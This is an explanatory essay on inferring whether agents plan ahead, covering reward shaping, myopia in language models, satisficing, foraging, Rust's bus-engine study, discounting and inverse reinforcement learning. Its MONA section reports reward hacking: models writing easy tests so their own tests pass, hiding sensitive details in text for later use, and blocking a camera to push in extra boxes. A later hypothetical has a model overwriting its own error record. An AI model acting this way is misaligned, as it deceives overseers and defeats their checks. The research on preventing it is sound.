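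A reward made for a shallow planner can lead a deeper one to the wrong choice. Suppose the later item is worth 2, so Q is 2 for taking and 1.8 for waiting. A greedy agent with these Q-values as rewards correctly takes the first item. A perfect planner with the same rewards counts the later item twice, gets 1.8 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.6 for waiting, and waits. Reward shaping avoids this by adding the discounted value of the next situation to each reward and subtracting the value of the current one. With the original items, the reward is then 2 − 2.7 = −0.7 for taking, 0 + 2.7 − 2.7 = 0 for waiting, and 3 − 3 = 0 for collecting the later item. The greedy agent and the perfect planner both compare −0.7 with 0 and wait.

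Shaping never changes which policy is optimal, so an observer of a perfect planner can't tell the original reward from the shaped one. The shaped reward, however, lets a planner act well without looking ahead, which the original does not. *Toward Computationally Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Reward Shaping* (2023) proposes choosing, from the rewards that fit the behaviour, one that requires less planning. But calculating the ideal shaping means solving the whole planning problem first, so any reduction in computation has to come from approximations.

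### An overseer who looks ahead

Instead of setting an internal reward in advance, designers can have an overseer judge each action. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) do this in *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent learns a sequence of actions that earns a high reward in a way its designers didn't intend. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an early action with later rewards, so it reinforces the first step of such a sequence. MONA credits each action only with its immediate reward and the overseer's approval, which reflects how useful the overseer expects the action to be in the long run. The agent therefore doesn't learn to set up a later reward that the overseer didn't foresee.

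Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three environments. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself, and its final reward depended on passing its own tests. Ordinary training taught it to write easy tests, so its reward rose while its programs got worse. With MONA, an overseer judged the tests when the model wrote them, and the programs improved. In the second, a language model had to prepare a loan application for review without the sensitive details and then decide on the loan. The reward favoured biased decisions, and ordinary training taught the model to hide those details in the text for its own later use. MONA did not teach it to do this. In the third, an agent in a grid was supposed to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. The ordinary agent learned to block the camera with a box and then push in more boxes, while the MONA agent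 pushed in one box and stopped.

In all three, the hack takes at least two steps and the overseer has no reason to approve the first one. MONA does not protect against a hack that takes a single step. An agent trained with MONA also misses good plans that the overseer can't recognise as good, because its foresight is no better than the overseer's.

Safety researchers argued about this kind of training for years before MONA. Sceptics point out that someone must predict the consequences of each action, which is harder than waiting to see them. An overseer has to grade an email before anyone replies, while an ordinary trainer can wait for the reply. Sceptics also doubt that approval prevents manipulation. Suppose an agent writing a novel one paragraph at a time plans to fill it with propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, a capable overseer must predict the rest of the book, and the propaganda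 in that prediction may sway them. An overseer who can't predict in that much detail can't reward other ambitious plans either.

They also argue from the subtraction in the previous section, which turns any approval function into a reward for which a perfect planner would behave just as the greedy agent does. If the two behave alike, it's hard to see how one could be safer than the other. But the equivalence assumes that the agent can't affect the numbers. Suppose the later item is worth 1, so the overseer's approval is 2 for taking the earlier item and 0.9 for waiting, and a fault in the scoring program records 100 for anyone who collects the later item. A planner trained on the recorded rewards learns to wait, since 0.9 × 100 is 90, while an agent trained on approval still takes the earlier item. Defenders of approval argue more broadly that a small mistake in an ordinary reward can make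 an extreme long-term strategy optimal, whereas a small mistake in approval usually distorts only the step where it occurs. That seems right for faults the overseer doesn't know about, but it's much less reassuring if the agent can influence the overseer, because then the approval itself is at fault.

### Next-token prediction

Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and their basic training scores them on predicting the next token, which sounds like a greedy procedure. In *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (December 2025), Blondel, Sander and colleagues prove that each such model corresponds to exactly one model of another kind, which scores each complete text and gives it a probability proportional to the exponential of that score. The correspondence is a special case of the softmax Bellman equation.

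Let s be the text so far, y a possible next token and r(s, y) the contribution of that token to the score of the whole text. Define

q(s, y) = r(s, y) + V(s + y), with V(s) = log Σ exp(q(s, y)),

where s + y is the text with the token added, the sum runs over all possible next tokens, and V is 0 once the text is finished. If the model picks each token with probability exp(q(s, y) − V(s)), multiplying these probabilities along a text cancels every V except the first one. What remains is the exponential of the text's total score, divided by a constant. So V carries everything that could still follow into the choice of the next token.

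For example, suppose there are three possible texts, each with a score of 2. One is "take", and the other two begin with "wait" and end differently. Each should have a probability of 1/3, so a model that chooses one token at a time must start with "wait" 2/3 of the time. The formula gives the same answer, since V after "wait" is log(2e²), which gives "wait" a weight of 2e², twice the weight of "take". The model gets the first token right only if its number for "wait" includes both endings.

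In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) had reached the related conclusion that any language model's raw next-token scores are the optimal action values of a softmax planner for some reward on tokens. They warn that this reward may not be smooth or well behaved. *Direct Value Optimization* (2025) extends the argument to actions made up of several tokens, such as a reasoning step.

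None of this is evidence that a particular model plans. The earlier result for softmax policies shows that every language model, even a network with random weights, has some reward that fits it. A network could produce its number for "wait" by evaluating the endings or by having memorised how often "wait" comes first, and only evidence about its internals could show which it did.

Blondel and colleagues also show that the two kinds of model have the same best solution when trained on the same texts, but training may not find it. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* describes a minimal planning task on which both the Transformer and Mamba architectures fail. During training, a model is given the correct earlier tokens of each answer. It can use them to predict the later tokens without learning to choose the first ones, which requires planning. When it has to write the whole answer itself,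 it fails even on problems like those in its training data.

### Caring about the output or about its effects

People who hoped that myopic AI systems would be safer had to say what such a system would be myopic about. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* distinguishes three possibilities. A model may not think about the future at all, may place no value on it, or may choose its actions without regard to their effects. The paper calls the third "consequence-blindness".

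*How LLMs are and are not myopic* argues that training on human text encourages models to think about the future, because predicting the next move in a chess game is easier for someone who works out the replies. It also argues that training doesn't make models value only the next prediction. A Transformer's later computations can draw on its earlier ones, so training adjusts the earlier ones to be useful later, sometimes making the prediction of the next token worse. Researchers at the company Conjecture blocked this adjustment in informal experiments on models of 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Performance fell minimally for the smallest model and by more as size increased, but the researchers published no figures, and the paper doesn't treat the result as strong evidence.

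However, training on human text is consequence-blind, meaning that it doesn't reward a prediction for its effect on later text. Suppose that "heads" and "tails" are equally common in the training texts, and that "heads" always ends the text while "tails" precedes a string of random digits. A model that favoured predictions leading to easily predicted text would predict "heads" too often. Training penalises this because the text already exists and the prediction can't change what comes next. This reasoning is weaker when models train on text that they or similar models have written.

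*Partial Agency* explains why learning so often has this effect. Suppose a network could make a later question much easier by giving a slightly worse answer to an earlier one. Training would penalise the part that gave the worse answer and reward every part that did well on the later question, including parts that had not helped make it easier. The part that gave the worse answer would take the penalty but get only a share of the reward, so training tends to weaken it. Reinforcement learning can support such a strategy because it credits earlier actions for later rewards.

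In the discussion of *Partial Agency*, Wei Dai objected that a model can be myopic in time and still choose outputs for their effects. Its goal might be a low value in the part of the computer's memory that stores its error on the current question. Such a model would answer accurately as long as that was the best way to lower the number. If it became capable enough, it might output something that exploited a flaw in the computer and overwrote the number. A discount factor of zero would not prevent this, because the number would drop within the same step.

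For this reason, one proposal defines an agent as myopic if its goal concerns only its output and not anything the output causes. A model whose only goal is to give the most accurate prediction meets this definition, but Wei Dai's model does not. The definition restricts the agent's motives but hardly restricts its behaviour, since the output it aims for could be whatever a far-sighted planner would do. For example, a model that predicts the actions of someone seeking power will describe actions meant to gain power for that person, not for the model. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* cautions that a myopic training objective may still produce a model with other aims.

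An agent that only wants to match a record of a patient planner's choices will wait at the first door, as the planner did. If both learn that someone has since emptied the second door, the planner takes the 2, but the agent matching the record still waits.

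## When does a fixed threshold amount to optimal choice?

A perfect planner would accept the first offer above a fixed level if offers kept arriving from the same distribution at a constant cost or delay, because turning one down would put the planner back where it started. An agent can follow the same rule without forecasting later offers. The optimal level depends on the offers, the cost and the delay, so an observer can change one of these and see whether the agent's threshold moves as a planner's would.

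### Offers between 0 and 1

In 1955 Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, proposed that people look through their options one at a time and stop at the first that is good enough. He called this *satisficing*, a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice", and contrasted it with comparing every option to find the best. But the two can coincide. *Sequential Search with Recall* (2021) points out that when each look at a new option costs something, the optimal strategy also stops at the first option above some value, which economists call the *reservation level*.

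Suppose an agent gets offers one at a time, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and accepts the first one above 0.8. On average it sees five offers and ends up with 0.9. A greedy agent would instead take the first offer, because it gets 0 for declining.

A perfect planner that pays 0.02 per offer and doesn't discount would have the same policy. If its best offer so far is r, one more offer helps only if it exceeds r, and the expected improvement is

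∫ (x − r) dx from r to 1 = (1 − r)²/2.

At r = 0.8 the improvement is 0.02, exactly the price of another offer. Another offer is worth its price below 0.8 but not above it. The improvement shrinks as r rises, so a planner that stops now would never want to resume later. As long as earlier offers stay open, a planner that considers just one more offer therefore stops at the same point as a planner with an unlimited horizon.

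A perfect planner that pays no price but discounts future rewards can also have a threshold of 0.8. If it declines an offer worth r, then one step later it can take the better of r and a new offer, which is worth r² + (1 − r²)/2 = (1 + r²)/2 on average. It is indifferent between accepting and declining when r = γ(1 + r²)/2. At r = 0.8 the average is 0.82, so γ = 0.8/0.82, or about 0.976. A price of 0.01 combined with a discount factor of about 0.988 gives the same threshold.

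If every offer doubles in value, so that offers run from 0 to 2, a satisficer with a fixed standard still accepts anything above 0.8. The planner that pays 0.02 per offer raises its threshold to about 1.72, where the expected improvement, (2 − r)²/4, equals that cost. The planner that discounts doubles its threshold to 1.6, because every quantity it compares has doubled.

| Environment | Satisficer | Pays 0.02 per offer | Discounts at 0.976 |
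|---|---|---|---|
| Offers from 0 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Offers from 0 to 2 | 0.80 | 1.72 | 1.60 |
| Offers from 0 to 1, twice the wait between them | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Offers from 0 to 1, with an extra fee of 0.02 each | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Stretching the offers quickly separates the satisficer from both planners, because an agent that turns down an offer of 1 can't have a threshold of 0.8. It separates the planners from each other slowly, because they disagree only about offers between 1.6 and 1.72, roughly one offer in seventeen. Doubling the wait separates the planners better, provided the cost is charged per offer and not for the time spent waiting, but it can't separate the planner that pays from the satisficer. An extra fee changes both planners' thresholds by almost the same amount.

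These tests assume that the satisficer's standard is fixed. A satisficer that aims for 80 per cent of the best possible offer would also raise its threshold to 1.6 when the best possible offer rises to 2, so an observer would have to change the wait or the fee to distinguish it from the discounting planner.

### A list in a fixed order

Often an observer sees only which options were available and which one the agent took. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, describe an employer who interviews candidates in alphabetical order and hires the first who is good enough, or the last one if nobody is. They prove that her choices always match those of someone who picks the best candidate according to a fixed ranking. In this ranking, the candidates who are good enough come first, in alphabetical order, followed by the rest in reverse alphabetical order.

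For example, suppose candidates a, b, c and d have qualities −1, −2, 1 and 3, and the employer's standard is 0. The ranking is then c, d, b, a. She hires c whenever c applies, d if c doesn't, and b if only a and b apply. An observer who assumes that she maximises will conclude that she prefers c to d, although d is much better by her own measure. She hires c over d because c meets her standard and comes first alphabetically.

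Ariel Rubinstein and Yuval Salant proposed in 2006 that economists study choices from lists, where the order is part of the data. Recording the order lets economists detect satisficing. *The Complexity of Shelflisting* (2016), which uses their framework to study how a seller might arrange products, notes that moving an item towards the front makes a satisficer more likely to pick it. If the employer interviews in reverse alphabetical order, she hires d, while a maximiser with the ranking c, d, b, a still hires c.

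The observer has to know the search order. If the order can change unseen between choices, satisficing rules out nothing, because any hire is consistent with it when every candidate is good enough. Aguiar, Boccardi and Dean (2015), in *Satisficing and Stochastic Choice*, show that repeated choices can make satisficing testable again when the order varies at random. In their model, a person's choice can vary only among options that are good enough, and the person's other choices must look like ordinary maximisation.

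Varying the order still leaves part of the employer's values hidden. When c and d both apply, whoever comes first gets the job, so no reordering shows that d is better than c. Someone who wanted to help her hire well could learn from her choices which candidates she finds acceptable, but not which of them she would value most.

### Watching the search

Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, recorded how people searched and what they finally chose. New York University students chose among amounts of money, each written in words as a string of additions and subtractions. The best option was the largest amount, whatever a student's tastes, but students had to do arithmetic to find it. A screen showed 10, 20 or 40 options, each with three or seven operations.

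In the standard version, 22 students made 657 choices without a time limit. They missed the best option 38 per cent of the time and gave up an average of $3.12 per round, 17 per cent of the most they could have earned. With 40 options of seven operations each, they missed the best option 65 per cent of the time. This is poor performance by the usual test of rationality.

In another version, 76 students could change their selection at any time during a two-minute round. They were paid for the option they had selected at a random moment that was revealed only afterwards. This gave them a reason to switch whenever they found a better option, so the sequence of selections gave evidence of how they searched.

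If people evaluate one option at a time and keep the best, each new selection should be worth at least as much as the one before. Almost 70 per cent of the students followed this pattern in more than 90 per cent of their switches. Caplin and colleagues estimated a reservation level for each type of screen, using the 68 students who followed the pattern clearly better than chance. Students kept searching below this level and stopped above it in about 86 per cent of cases with the simpler sums and 78 per cent with the harder ones, compared with 50 per cent for random stopping. A fixed time budget explains the stopping less well, because students who started with a valuable option stopped early, while those who switched most often took longest. Caplin and colleagues also tried a model in which students examine every option but miscalculate. It needed very large errors, and it still predicted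 better choices on the big, complicated screens than the students made.

Most of the students used something like a threshold, but it only partly matched the optimal one. Caplin and colleagues prove that for a searcher with a fixed mental cost per option, the optimal reservation level falls as the cost rises and doesn't depend on the number of options. The students' level did fall when the sums got harder, for example from $10.05 to $8.41 in the standard version with ten options. But it also rose with the number of options, from $10.05 for ten simple sums to $16.38 for forty, when the optimal level would have stayed the same.

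To explain the students' choices as optimal search, an observer would have to let the cost of evaluating a sum vary with the size of the screen. Caplin and colleagues drew the amounts from a known exponential distribution, so the observer can calculate the cost implied by each threshold from the formula for the expected improvement. For a student who cares only about the average payoff, evaluating a simple sum would have to cost about 32 cents on a screen of ten options and about 6 cents on a screen of forty, even though the sums had the same number of operations on both screens. Similarly, the dislike of waiting had to grow with the value behind the second door.

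Optimal search also predicts that the threshold will fall during a round in the random-payment version, because a later discovery is less likely to count. Caplin and colleagues found no sign of this. They suggest that the students satisfice for the reason Simon gave: they use a rule of thumb that works adequately in many settings, without tuning it to each one. The students did respond somewhat to the incentives, and their thresholds were lower under random payment on four of the six types of screen. Unlike the fixed 0.8, then, their threshold varies with the conditions, though not as an optimal searcher's would.

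### When to leave a patch

A threshold can also govern when to give something up. As an animal eats, the food in a patch runs down, and the animal must decide when to move to another patch. According to Eric Charnov's *marginal value theorem* of 1976, a forager maximises its long-run intake by leaving when its current rate of intake falls to the average rate for the habitat, including travel time.

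To see why, let g(t) be the food the animal gets in t minutes at a patch and τ the travel time between patches. Its long-run rate is g(t)/(t + τ), and setting the derivative with respect to t to zero gives

g′(t) = g(t)/(t + τ).

The left side is the current rate of intake and the right side is the average rate. If g(t) = √t, the best length of stay equals the travel time. With four minutes of travel, the forager stays four minutes and gets 2 units every eight minutes. This is an average of 0.25 units per minute, which is also its rate of intake when it leaves.

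The rule is local because the forager only compares two rates and never imagines the next patch. From outside the patch, it needs only the average rate, which it might estimate from recent meals. If travel time rises to nine minutes, the best stay is also nine minutes and the threshold drops to about 0.167. A forager that kept the old threshold of 0.25 would still leave after four minutes, but its long-run intake would be only about 8 per cent below the best possible.

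Even simpler rules can match the theorem in one habitat. *Continuous foraging behavior shapes patch-leaving decisions in pigeons* (Hidalgo-Gadea, Güntürkün and colleagues, 2026) lists leaving after a fixed number of items, after a fixed time, or after a spell without food. In the habitat with four minutes of travel, "leave after 2 units", "leave after four minutes" and "leave when intake drops to 0.25" all produce the same behaviour. But if the forager comes across a rare patch twice as rich, it leaves after one minute under the counting rule, after four under the timing rule, and after sixteen, the optimal time, under the rate threshold.

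Real foragers generally adjust in the direction the theorem predicts, but they get the level wrong. All four of Blanchard and Hayden's monkeys stayed longer in a patch when travel took longer. *PET-measured human dopamine synthesis capacity and receptor availability* used simulations to find the best leaving thresholds in four environments, which ranged from 5.88 with long travel and fast depletion to 8.04 with short travel and slow depletion. The human participants adjusted their thresholds to both travel time and depletion, but stayed too long in every environment. In *Dopamine Modulates Dynamic Decision-Making during Foraging*, all 39 participants stayed too long, by an average of 8.0 seconds. The paper also cites evidence that behaviour comes close to optimal once the analyst removes this constant bias and looks only at differences between conditions.

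The bias might be a preference or a mistake. In the √t example, a forager that stays nine minutes when travel takes four is behaving optimally if each journey carries a penalty, beyond the time it takes, equivalent to 0.83 units of food. Predators could impose such a penalty in the wild, and both human studies mention them as a possible reason for staying too long. Another possible explanation in the PET study is a bias in how people learn, which could distort their estimate of the average. That would be a mistake in planning rather than a preference for staying.

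*Reward maximization assessed using a sequential patch depletion task* reports that rats stayed too long in a patch when travel delays were short but left too early when delays were long. This is some evidence against a simple dislike of travel, because a fixed dislike of each journey would make them stay too long at every delay.

### One manager and his bus engines

The threshold economists have studied most closely belonged to Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, and had to decide when to replace engines. In a 1987 study, the economist John Rust examined whether Zurcher's decisions fitted a manager who looks ahead better than one who doesn't. *Identification and Estimation of Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Choice Games* (2025), which reuses the data, reports 162 buses and 15,406 monthly records, with engines replaced on average after about five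 years and more than 200,000 miles. Rust's main estimates use 104 of the buses. *Sufficient Statistics for Unobserved Heterogeneity in Structural Dynamic Logit Models* (2018) reports that 45 of these never got a new engine, 58 got one and a single bus got two.

Each month in Rust's model, Zurcher either keeps an engine and pays a running cost that rises with mileage, or replaces it at a large fixed cost, which resets the mileage to zero. The optimal policy is to replace an engine once its mileage reaches a threshold. Conlon's *Single-agent dynamic optimization models* explains that a strict threshold couldn't account for Zurcher replacing one engine while keeping another with more miles on it. Rust therefore added random shocks to the monthly costs, which turns the policy into softmax choice.

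Rust fitted the model with a monthly discount factor of 0.9999 and again with a discount factor of 0, which makes Zurcher greedy. The greedy version can account for engine replacements only with very high running costs, because it ignores the later benefits of a new engine. *Structural Estimation of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2020) takes from Rust an average replacement cost of $7,513 for the buses with 1975 engines, and uses it to convert its own cost estimates into dollars. With the same conversion, Rust's far-sighted version implies that an engine with 200,000 miles costs just under $70 a month more to run than a new one, while the greedy version implies about $2,800 a month more.

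The far-sighted version also fitted the decisions better. Across the 104 buses, Rust's likelihood-ratio statistic was about 12.8, above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5 per cent level. For the 1975 engines alone it was about 3.7, just short of significance.

This test depends on an assumption about the shape of the costs. Rust assumed that running cost rises linearly with mileage. The log-odds of replacement must then also rise linearly if Zurcher is greedy, but they flatten out if he looks ahead, because he will soon replace a very old engine anyway and further miles add little to its future costs. A greedy manager whose monthly costs flattened in the same way would fit just as well, and Conlon warns that one can often write down such a model. Conlon suggests asking whether the fitted costs are reasonable, which counts heavily against $2,800 a month, and looking for something that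 changes future payoffs without changing current ones. Abbring and Daljord show that even this can leave more than one discount factor possible.

Rejecting the greedy version doesn't establish that Zurcher planned as the other version assumes. *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity* (2021), which uses the same model to find replacement rules that hold up when mileage forecasts are wrong, explicitly does not try to describe how he decided. Later work has also found better-fitting explanations that involve different preferences or different knowledge. Lu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Did Harold Zuercher Have Time-Separable Preferences?*, let him care about when uncertainty resolves as well as about costs. This improved the fit, and their estimates suggest that he preferred to find out later. The change matters for policy. If a subsidy programme removed the monthly uncertainty about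 mileage and paid a fixed sum instead, the payment that would leave Zurcher as well off as before is $120 a month under the richer preferences and $61.60 under the standard version.

*Structural Estimation of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* keeps the ordinary preferences but changes what Zurcher knows. In its model, an engine is in good or bad condition, which he can't observe directly but can judge from how far the bus runs each month. For the 1975 engines, the log-likelihood rose from −4,495 to −3,819, although some of that gain probably comes from predicting mileage, which the likelihood also covers. An engine with 300,000 miles would cost about $28 a month to maintain in good condition and $120 in bad condition, so a mileage threshold may have been a proxy for a judgement about the engine's condition.

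## How can limited foresight be told apart from impatience?

An observer can find out whether an agent looks ahead at all by changing a later payoff and watching whether the agent's present choice changes. A weak response could mean either that the agent is impatient and gives later rewards little weight, or that its foresight is limited and it can't predict them well. To tell which, the observer has to change how easy the future is to predict. Offering the agent a way to restrict its own later choices, the usual test for a self-control problem, is informative mainly when the agent accepts.

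### Discounting and changes of mind

So far, each step of delay has multiplied a reward by γ, so a reward t steps away has a weight of γᵗ. Economists call this *exponential discounting*. The weight falls by the same proportion at every step, so two rewards keep their relative values as they come closer. An agent with γ = 0.5 prefers a reward of 2 now to 3 one step later, and also prefers 2 in five steps to 3 in six.

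*Hyperbolic discounting* uses the weight 1/(1 + kt) instead, where a larger k means steeper discounting. At k = 1 the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, falling fast at first and then slowly. At the first door, an agent with these weights compares 2 with 3/2 and takes the 2. Five steps earlier, it would have compared 2/6 with 3/7 and preferred the later item. Its preference reverses just because time has passed. According to *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011), Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that exponential discounting is the only rule based on delay alone that avoids such reversals. Many behavioural studies suggest that hyperbolic weights describe people better than exponential ones.

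*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) illustrates the problem with a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step −16, and enjoying the benefits a step later 30. With the weights 1/(1 + t), the full plan is worth

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

at the start, so it beats staying at home, which is worth 0. Once the agent has bought the membership, the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and now skipping the exercise looks better.

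An exponential discounter can't get into this position. At the start, it values the full plan at −1 + γ(−16 + 30γ). If that is positive, then −16 + 30γ, the value of exercising after the purchase, must be positive too.

A hyperbolic agent can deal with its own changes of mind in three ways. A *resolute* agent makes the plan that looks best at the start and sticks to it. A *naive* agent makes a new plan at every step, each time assuming it will follow that plan to the end. A *sophisticated* agent predicts what it will want later and picks the best action now, given those later choices. All three kinds of policy exist in any environment whose episodes end.

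To tell limited foresight apart from impatience, suppose the gym also sells a contract for 0.5 that charges a member a penalty of 2 for skipping the exercise. Under the contract, exercising (−1) is better than skipping (−2).

| Agent | At the start | With a membership bought one step ago | Offered the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute | Buys | Exercises | Declines it, has no need of it |
| Naive | Buys | Skips | Declines it, expects to exercise anyway |
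| Sophisticated | Stays at home | Would skip | Buys it with the membership, then exercises |
| Exponential, γ = 0.5 | Stays at home | Would skip | Declines it and stays at home |
| Greedy | Stays at home | Would skip | Declines it and stays at home |

Without the contract, the bottom three agents have the same policy, although the sophisticated agent thinks hardest about the future and the greedy one doesn't think about it at all. The contract separates the sophisticated agent from the rest because that agent values the full plan at 1, which is more than the fee, as long as it can guarantee that it will exercise.

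The naive agent pays for a membership and never uses it, so an observer who assumes exponential discounting has to conclude that it enjoys owning one. The resolute agent exercises only if it bought the membership as part of an earlier plan. If it were given a membership at the start, it would plan from there, find exercise worth −1 and skip it. An observer who doesn't record when the plan began will therefore see it act differently in what looks like the same situation.

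Naive agents can put things off indefinitely. In *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (2015), a smoker can quit at any time, at a cost, or die painfully at the end. A smoker who re-solves this problem at every moment, weighting costs at delay t by 1/(1 + t), never quits. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) uses a simpler present bias, in which the agent multiplies present costs by a fixed number above 1. In its two-period example, naive and sophisticated agents make the same poor choice for different reasons.

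An agent that foresees its own weakness may pay for something that looks useless. *Planning with Multiple Biases* (2017) describes a gym that sells a basic membership and a more expensive deluxe one. An optimal agent would buy the basic membership and go to a yoga class. A sophisticated agent, meaning one that knows its own biases, buys neither if its only bias is present bias, because it knows it won't go. If it also hates to waste money it has already spent, it buys the deluxe membership, because the thought of wasting the higher price will get it to the class. An observer who ignored this motive would infer that the agent wanted the deluxe extras.

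### A patient agent with a blurred view

All of these agents know what the later rewards are worth. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2022) drops that assumption. Its agent is perfectly patient, valuing a reward the same whenever it comes, but must estimate later rewards from noisy mental simulations. The paper shows that this agent behaves as though it discounted the future.

Let u be the true value of a reward t steps away. Rewards of its kind have a mean of μ and a variance of σᵤ². The agent imagines the reward and gets an impression x = u + ε, where the error ε averages zero and has a variance of σ²t, growing in proportion to the delay. A sensible agent doesn't take x at face value. It starts from the mean and moves only part of the way towards its impression, so its estimate is μ + w(x − μ) for some weight w. The expected squared error of this estimate is

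(1 − w)²σᵤ² + w²σ²t.

A small w ignores what is special about this reward, and a large w lets in too much noise. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

w = σᵤ²/(σᵤ² + σ²t) = 1/(1 + kt), with k = σ²/σᵤ².

Gabaix and Laibson assume normal distributions, which make this exactly the Bayesian estimate. Since the errors average out, the average estimate of a reward worth u is μ + (u − μ)/(1 + kt). If μ is zero, the average is u/(1 + kt), which is hyperbolic discounting.

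Here k measures noise relative to the spread of the values and does not reflect taste. The exact hyperbola requires the noise variance to grow linearly, but the discount rate declines whenever the variance grows linearly or ever more slowly. The model produces exponential discounting only if the noise variance grows exponentially, an assumption Gabaix and Laibson call heroic.

In one example, a driver sees a pothole ahead. Swerving now would mean a loss of 2 and hitting the hole a loss of 4, but potholes usually cause a loss of about 1 and this one is hard to make out. With a variance of 1 among potholes and a noise variance of 9, the driver gives what they see a weight of 1/(1 + 9) = 1/10. Their average estimate of the loss is therefore 1 + (4 − 1)/10 = 1.3, which is less than the loss from swerving, so they keep going. The driver presumably cares what happens a few seconds from now, but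 makes the same choice as someone who doesn't.

Gabaix and Laibson also imagine a "confused social scientist" who knows the true values and fits a standard model of noisy choice to these agents. The scientist recovers the weights 1/(1 + kt) and reports them as a time preference. Observing more choices of the same kind wouldn't correct the mistake, because the fitted model predicts exactly how often the agents choose each option.

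At the two doors, a patient agent with μ = 0 and k = 1 gives the later item an average estimate of 1.5 and usually takes the 2. This is another reading of the same choice, and it matters for the household robot that could deliver the later item one step from now. An agent with γ = 0.5 would still want the 2, while the patient agent would want the 3 if it could see its value.

Both the hyperbolic discounter and the patient agent reverse their preferences as rewards get closer, but the patient agent does so because it learns more about their value. Its poor forecasts give it no reason to commit to a choice early. Its present estimate is already its best guess at what it will think later, so it doesn't expect to change its mind in any particular direction, even though an observer who knew the true values could predict the change. Committing early would only mean deciding with worse information.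 Gabaix and Laibson therefore predict that such agents never pay to restrict their own choices, whereas a sophisticated agent with a self-control problem sometimes will.

The evidence on commitment mildly favours Gabaix and Laibson's account. They note that markets offer few products whose only purpose is to bind the buyer, apart from things like website blockers. Most experiments that offer people commitment find weak demand for it and little or no willingness to pay. But a naive hyperbolic agent doesn't want commitment either, as the gym contract shows, and nor does an exponential one. Declining the contract therefore rules out very little, though paying for it is good evidence that a person has a self-control problem and has noticed it.

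### Why greedy choices say so little

Suppose the observer has established that an agent is greedy, and wants to use its choices to plan well on its behalf. Adding the same bonus to the reward of every action available in a situation doesn't change the agent's choices, because a greedy agent only compares actions within one situation. The same is true of a greedy softmax agent, which chooses at random, because the bonus multiplies the weight of every action in the situation by the same factor and leaves the probabilities unchanged. The observer therefore can't learn the size of the bonus from the agent's choices, however many it sees.

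A planner cares about the bonus because its earlier choices decide whether it ever reaches that situation. Suppose the second door offers a choice between the item worth 3 and walking away for 0. If the place is freezing, which takes 5 off everything the agent can do there, taking the item is worth −2 and walking away −5. The greedy agent behaves identically in the warm and cold versions. But at γ = 0.9, waiting at the first door is worth 2.7 in the warm version and −1.8 in the cold one, against 2 for the early item. A helper that plans ahead needs to know which version is true, but it can't tell from the agent's choices.

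A softmax planner's choices also leave one number per situation undetermined, but this ambiguity does much less harm because it amounts to reward shaping, which never changes the best plan. An observer who adds 5 to the reward for every action at the second door must subtract γ × 5 from the reward for each step certain to lead there. With a greedy agent, γ is 0, so the observer subtracts nothing to offset the 5.

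Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two rewards produce the same softmax policy if and only if they differ only by reward shaping and by shifts of reward among an action's possible outcomes that keep the average reward the same. An observer who knows the discount factor and the transition probabilities, and who correctly assumes that the agent is a softmax planner, can therefore recover a reward that ranks every policy correctly. This holds both for softmax choice over optimal action values and for the version with a bonus for randomness. With a perfect planner, even an observer who sees all the optimal actions learns which policies are best but generally not how the others rank, unless there is just one state with two actions.

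These guarantees hold only if the helper uses the reward in the same environment and with the same discount factor. Skalse and Abate prove that the guarantees fail when the discount factor changes, provided that the agent's action affects what happens next in at least one situation. If its actions never affected what happens next, discounting would make no difference to its choices.

The two doors show how the failure happens. An agent with γ = 0.5 and rewards of 2 for taking, 0 for waiting and 3 for the later item values waiting at 0 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If the rewards were instead 2, 1 and 1, it would value waiting at 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, so a softmax planner would choose with the same probabilities. For a helper planning on the agent's behalf at γ = 0.9, waiting is worth 2.7 with the original rewards, so the helper should wait. With the alternative rewards, waiting is worth 1.9, so the helper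 should take the 2.

Bringing the two discount factors closer together doesn't restore the guarantee. Skalse and Abate use a distance between rewards, from 0 to 1, that limits how badly optimising one reward can turn out when judged by another. For any two different discount factors, however close, the rewards that fit a given policy include some at a distance of 1 from each other. This is a worst case and can require strange rewards. Suppose the agent discounts at 0.5 and the helper at 0.51. Under the original rewards, the helper should take the 2. Rewards of −50 for waiting and 103 for the later item fit the agent's behaviour equally well, but under them the helper should wait. Most people would reject these rewards as implausible, so reasonable limits on the size of rewards restore some protection when the discount factors are close. Such limits give much less protection when the agent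 is greedy and the helper plans at 0.9, where a cold room is enough to reverse the decision.

A change in the environment can also remove the guarantee. Suppose an action flips a fair coin. A reward of 10 either way and a reward of 20 for heads alone have the same average, so a planner that maximises expected reward behaves the same under both. If the coin becomes biased, the averages differ and the planner's behaviour may differ too.

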